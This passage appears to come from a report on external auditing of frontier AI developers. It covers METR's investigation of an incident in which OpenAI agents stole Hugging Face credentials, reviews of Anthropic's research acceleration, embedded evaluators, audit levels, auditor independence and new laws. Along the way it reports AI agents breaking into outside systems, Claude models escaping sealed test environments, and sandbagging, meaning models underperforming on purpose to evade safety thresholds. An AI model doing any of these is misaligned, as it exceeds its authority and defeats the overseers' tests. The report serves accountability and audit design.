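Agreement between the METR and OpenAI reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be, because METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report. Hugging Face's evidence is more independent. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had just found, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

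### How much the investigators could see

In its first four days of work, spread over two visits to OpenAI, METR relied on about 285 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and for the third visit OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR substantially revised its report as the evidence grew.

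They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, though many of the transcripts had small gaps.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught several errors, expected that others remained, and said it could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. It also said it could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

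METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR said that the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

Even an unpaid assessor can have a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said these concerns had influenced some of its judgements while it was drafting and negotiating the text, but it stood by its conclusions. Central funding would remove the Gujarat auditors' risk of losing a client's fee, but not METR's risk of losing access.

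### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the past year. The most recent, published on 5 November 2026, covers the part of the August report about AI systems that speed up AI research. Faster research could bring more dangerous models sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR questioned the claim that those models had not crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and found it plausible that they had. This kind of disagreement matters most in a process assessment, because a company that thinks it is below a threshold has no reason to take the next precaution.

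In its document on its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that the pace of improvement was 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's companion report raised that estimate to 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's figure lies well inside METR's margin of error, and both rely on Anthropic's own index of test results, so METR's figure is a correction based on newer data, not an independent measurement.

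Insiders sometimes gave a less reassuring answer than outsiders. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. Some outsiders had also expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The outsiders became more concerned as they saw more of the company's data.

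Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who went further than the formal review. Based on the companion report and Anthropic's policy, she said the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not yet published a full reply. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

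Other people can't check most of these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. McCandlish agreed that the removals made METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right choice.

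That reason is plausible, but readers still get a verdict with little of the evidence for it. The surveyors' reports described what they had seen, so CMS could tell that hospital accreditors had graded some faults too low. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could check in the same way whether METR had been too lenient or too strict. METR did publish a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

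### The first embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such "embedded" evaluators could watch how a company trains and tests its models instead of seeing only the finished product.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo, an evaluation group, wants to do embedded work and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

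Access alone might not have been enough, however. OpenAI's own staff had all the access an embedded evaluator could have had, and they still allowed the test to continue on 27 June. An outside evaluator could have prevented the break-in only by seeing the alarm, taking it more seriously than the staff did, and reaching someone with the power to stop the test.

METR had begun to receive this access by 15 October, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said that it was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consultancy Accenture, and that METR would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. A company without a veto over the conclusions may still be able to remove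 the evidence for them, as Anthropic did in the November reports.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, directly, but was discussing trials in which nonprofit evaluators would use their own funds. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

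OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because it did not give the evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September.

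Evaluators also need staff willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two employees' account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who suspect they could lose their jobs may say less in interviews either way.

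No results from the embedded teams appear to have come out by late November. McCandlish said METR's reports of 5 November came from separate work that began well before the embedded programme. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered the real systems of other organisations.

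## How much of this evidence carries over to audits of AI developers?

The older evidence comes from nuclear plants, hospitals, factories and software suppliers. AI developers differ from these organisations in that only a few companies build the most advanced models, those companies can change their procedures within months, and auditors have no settled list of practices to check. Whether a finding carries over depends on what produced it.

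### A proposal for auditing AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of an AI developer as verifying the company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep and secure access to unpublished information for both. "Frontier" AI means general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. They say the audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it makes decisions and how it uses its computing power.

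The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader should rely on an audit's conclusions. They grade the audit, whereas the capability levels for software suppliers grade the company. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The US defence department similarly assigns "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to contractors' scores.

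| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in processes they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
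| 3, high | Several years | All models, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the bus company, a level 1 auditor would probably accept the job cards with two signatures. A level 2 auditor would also ask for the roster, but might ask at the wrong depot. At both levels, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

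Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. They counted an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. METR's August to October 2026 review had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews and data on computing power, but it covered one part of a risk report, not the whole company.

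The paper's lead author works at AVERI, an institute that specialises in AI auditing, and some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could carry out such audits. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could also gain from the proposal. They call the levels preliminary sketches, and their cost figures are loose estimates.

AI developers describe a narrower role for outsiders. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three functions for them: confirming that a company's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding to its capacity. The Forum sees this work as a complement to internal assessment, not a replacement for it.

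Brundage and colleagues also want outside audits to complement internal work, so their proposal differs from the Forum's mainly in scope. The Forum's three functions all begin with the company's own evaluations. An outsider who kept to those functions would have no reason to ask whether on-call staff stop a test when an alarm goes off, unless the company had already examined that.

### Score inflation when the company writes the standard

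Organisations gave themselves high scores when a high score brought a reward and the standard left room for interpretation. Both conditions hold for AI developers. A favourable safety verdict lets a company release a model sooner, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a release too early. Self-assessments by AI developers are therefore probably too favourable on average, but we can't estimate by how much from the older figures.

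In the World Health Organization's experience, countries' self-scores came much closer to outside scores once each level had a list of things that had to be in place. A comparable list might also bring AI developers' self-assessments closer to outside ones, but they have no such list. Brundage and colleagues note that in most places the law requires developers to have a safety policy but specifies little about what it must contain.

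The company can then set itself an easy standard instead of inflating its score. Suppose the bus company writes its own rule for refitting wheels and decides that one mechanic is enough. The depot with one night mechanic now complies, so its manager and an outside auditor will give it the same score, although the wheels are no safer than before. A small gap between inside and outside scores is reassuring only if someone outside the company has judged the standard.

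The small number of companies also limits what researchers can learn from the scores. If five of six developers rated themselves higher than outsiders did, ordinary disagreement could lead to at least five of the six doing so 11 per cent of the time. Researchers could compare many practices at each company, but one lenient auditor might influence all the ratings there.

### Would two AI auditors agree?

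Even with a published set of practices, a common scale and the same interviews, the software assessors in the SPICE trials had a median kappa of 0.62. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. Two AI auditors would first have to decide which practices matter, so they would probably agree less often than the software assessors did.

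A maturity model for AI safety could supply the missing practices and scale, but it would need its own trials because the SPICE results apply to a particular standard and the people trained to use it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and decide what counts as failure. This freedom lets an auditor pursue an unexpected lead and stops the company from choosing only tests it expects to pass. But it also makes reports harder to compare, and a company that can choose its auditor may pick the one with the most lenient criteria.

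Agreement between assessors can be measured even when there are few companies. El Emam and his colleagues did it at one aircraft manufacturer. An AI developer could let two teams separately rate the same release decisions and responses to alarms. By the estimates above, a second level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing data on whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access.

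### Independence in a very small market

In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and checks on readings led auditors to report more truthfully. AI auditors have the same reason to please whoever can replace them, but these measures are harder to copy because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 audit firms.

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. If a firm audited six AI developers for equal fees and had no other income, each would supply about 17 per cent, which is above both limits. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent, and eleven to stay below 10. Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or auditors with other sources of income.

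They would also ban fees that depend on the result, but they think this is not enough because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. A central fund for half a dozen companies should be fairly easy to run, but auditors would still depend on being invited back, as METR does. Assigning auditors at random could reduce that dependence if developers had to accept whichever qualified auditor they were given.

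Many people with the right skills have worked for an AI developer or may want to, and many own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and make other team members disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. If that would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's leadership. Training academics could also enlarge the pool. A register of auditors' shares would not show which auditors hope for a job offer from a developer.

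In a study of medical device plants, an inspector's results predicted recalls only on that inspector's first visit to a plant. A level 3 audit, however, keeps the same lead auditor for several years. The auditor may need that long to understand a company as complicated as an AI developer, and these companies change so quickly that looking in the same places each year may be less risky. Still, the device study is a good reason to bring in a second team from time to time.

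### Hazards outside the audit's scope

Auditors without an established standard still have to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose that they cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. When they compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm.

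That is useful evidence about known hazards, but a list that fits past incidents may omit the cause of the next one. The list also deliberately leaves out slow changes in society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Older industries also struggled with hazards outside their standards, and AI developers have much less operating history to help them correct a list.

Even a complete list doesn't guarantee that auditors will examine the right part of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is correct about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company as a whole. A company may have good controls on its best-known product but weak ones on an internal model with wider permissions, or protect its public service well but leave its model files exposed. An auditor who visits the bus company only by day makes the same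 error. An AI auditor who looked only at released models would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Accidents at half a dozen companies will be too rare to show whether auditors are checking the right things, but smaller incidents are more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Researchers could compare audit results with such incidents, as Ball and his colleagues did with device recalls. But developers often learn of them through their own monitoring, so a developer that monitors carefully may appear less safe than one that barely monitors at all.

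### Audits that go out of date

An AI developer can change a model's instructions, safety filters or access to tools far more often than a hospital rebuilds a ward. Brundage and colleagues say that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer revises its release procedure every three months and has an audit once a year, the latest audit report will describe an outdated procedure for at least nine months of the year.

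One proposal is to check each part of a developer's work at a frequency that matches how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. They would state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

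Insiders' constant presence is therefore even more valuable at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. But somebody also has to act on what insiders notice, as OpenAI's response to its June alarm showed.

### Secrecy and access

Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI developer's main product could be copied by a visitor with enough access. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

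Hurel and colleagues worked on this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including staff from AI developers. Hurel and colleagues identified seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- An outsider, or someone who has broken into an outsider's systems, steals the model.
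- Someone learns enough from the access to reconstruct what the model can do.
- Someone tampers with the model.
- Someone finds a way past its safety restrictions.
- Confidential information leaks by accident.
- Someone steals or misuses a login.
- Access continues after the work has ended.

The researchers rated how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending the model questions to examining its internals, training data and computing systems. They then matched the risks with precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. The ratings are based on expert judgement, and the researchers describe them as indicative. They can help decide which precautions to take first, but they don't measure how often outside evaluators cause leaks.

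The RUSI work concerns tests of models, whereas much of the evidence for a process audit is less dangerous to share. To examine OpenAI's response to the June alarm, an assessor would have needed the alarm log, the staff rota and the messages between responders. These records might reveal security weaknesses, but the assessor could understand them without the model's weights. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to restrict access to the model than to refuse a process audit.

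Auditors can read the most sensitive records on company premises or company devices, and a small part of the team can accept stricter confidentiality rules than the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary after the auditor had confirmed it was fair. Readers would still have to take much of the evidence on trust, as they do with METR's reports on Anthropic.

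### Models that behave differently when tested

Staff in older industries often change their behaviour when assessors arrive, but the equipment being inspected does not. An AI model, however, might recognise a test and respond differently from how it would in ordinary use.

One form of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to avoid crossing a safety threshold. In a level 2 audit, auditors would look for sandbagging by examining the model's internals. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

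Sandbagging can undermine a process audit even if all staff follow the rules. An auditor could confirm that the company ran all its required tests, recorded the results and applied its release rule correctly, but the decision would still be wrong if the model had hidden a dangerous ability. None of the older studies of assessors tested for this problem. A process auditor can at least ask how the company checks for sandbagging before relying on a test result.

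### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's AI safety act and to assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

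Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can still hope to be rehired the next year. The bill's section on audits does not make any public body responsible for licensing auditors or repeating their work.

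In that text, the developer also writes the safety framework that the auditor checks it against. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company responds to incidents and manages risks from internal use, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The bill concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An auditor could therefore report full compliance without examining whether a model encourages emotional dependence.

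Other parts of the Illinois law deal with problems seen in older industries. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer may impose security rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Employees must have an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. They receive monthly updates, and directors receive a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Boeing mechanics' complaints about a missing tool reached managers but went no higher. A quarterly summary could have brought such a complaint to the board.

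California has chosen voluntary audits. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and signed by the governor on 9 September, requires a state agency to publish by 1 January 2028 its criteria for approving independent verification organisations. A company that uses one may pay it market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or do poor work. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards will count as relevant evidence but will not settle the case. This gives developers a reason to seek an audit, and perhaps a reason to prefer a lenient one.

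CIO Dive reports that a second Californian law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to a CalMatters summary, which may not reflect the bill's final wording, it bars auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. The state could investigate violations and remove auditors from the register. Auditors could apparently still take a job with the company after finishing their report.

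In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme that emphasises self-policing. Each company promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. This requires a process audit, because testing a model cannot show whether those systems work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

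According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. Some auditors may therefore start work before the company has put in place the standards they are supposed to check.

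| | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The bill's audit section gives nobody this task, though state officials receive a redacted report |
| California | No | The company, if it wants an audit | A state agency approves and can suspend verification organisations, and the state keeps a register of auditors |
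| White House accord | No, but six companies have promised one | The company hires the auditor | No common arrangement, though a committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of risks than the main AI safety laws of California and New York. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms. The two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

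Brundage and colleagues also propose an official body to oversee AI auditors. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. It could also repeat part of an audit, starting with plain facts such as when staff received an alarm and whether they stopped the test.
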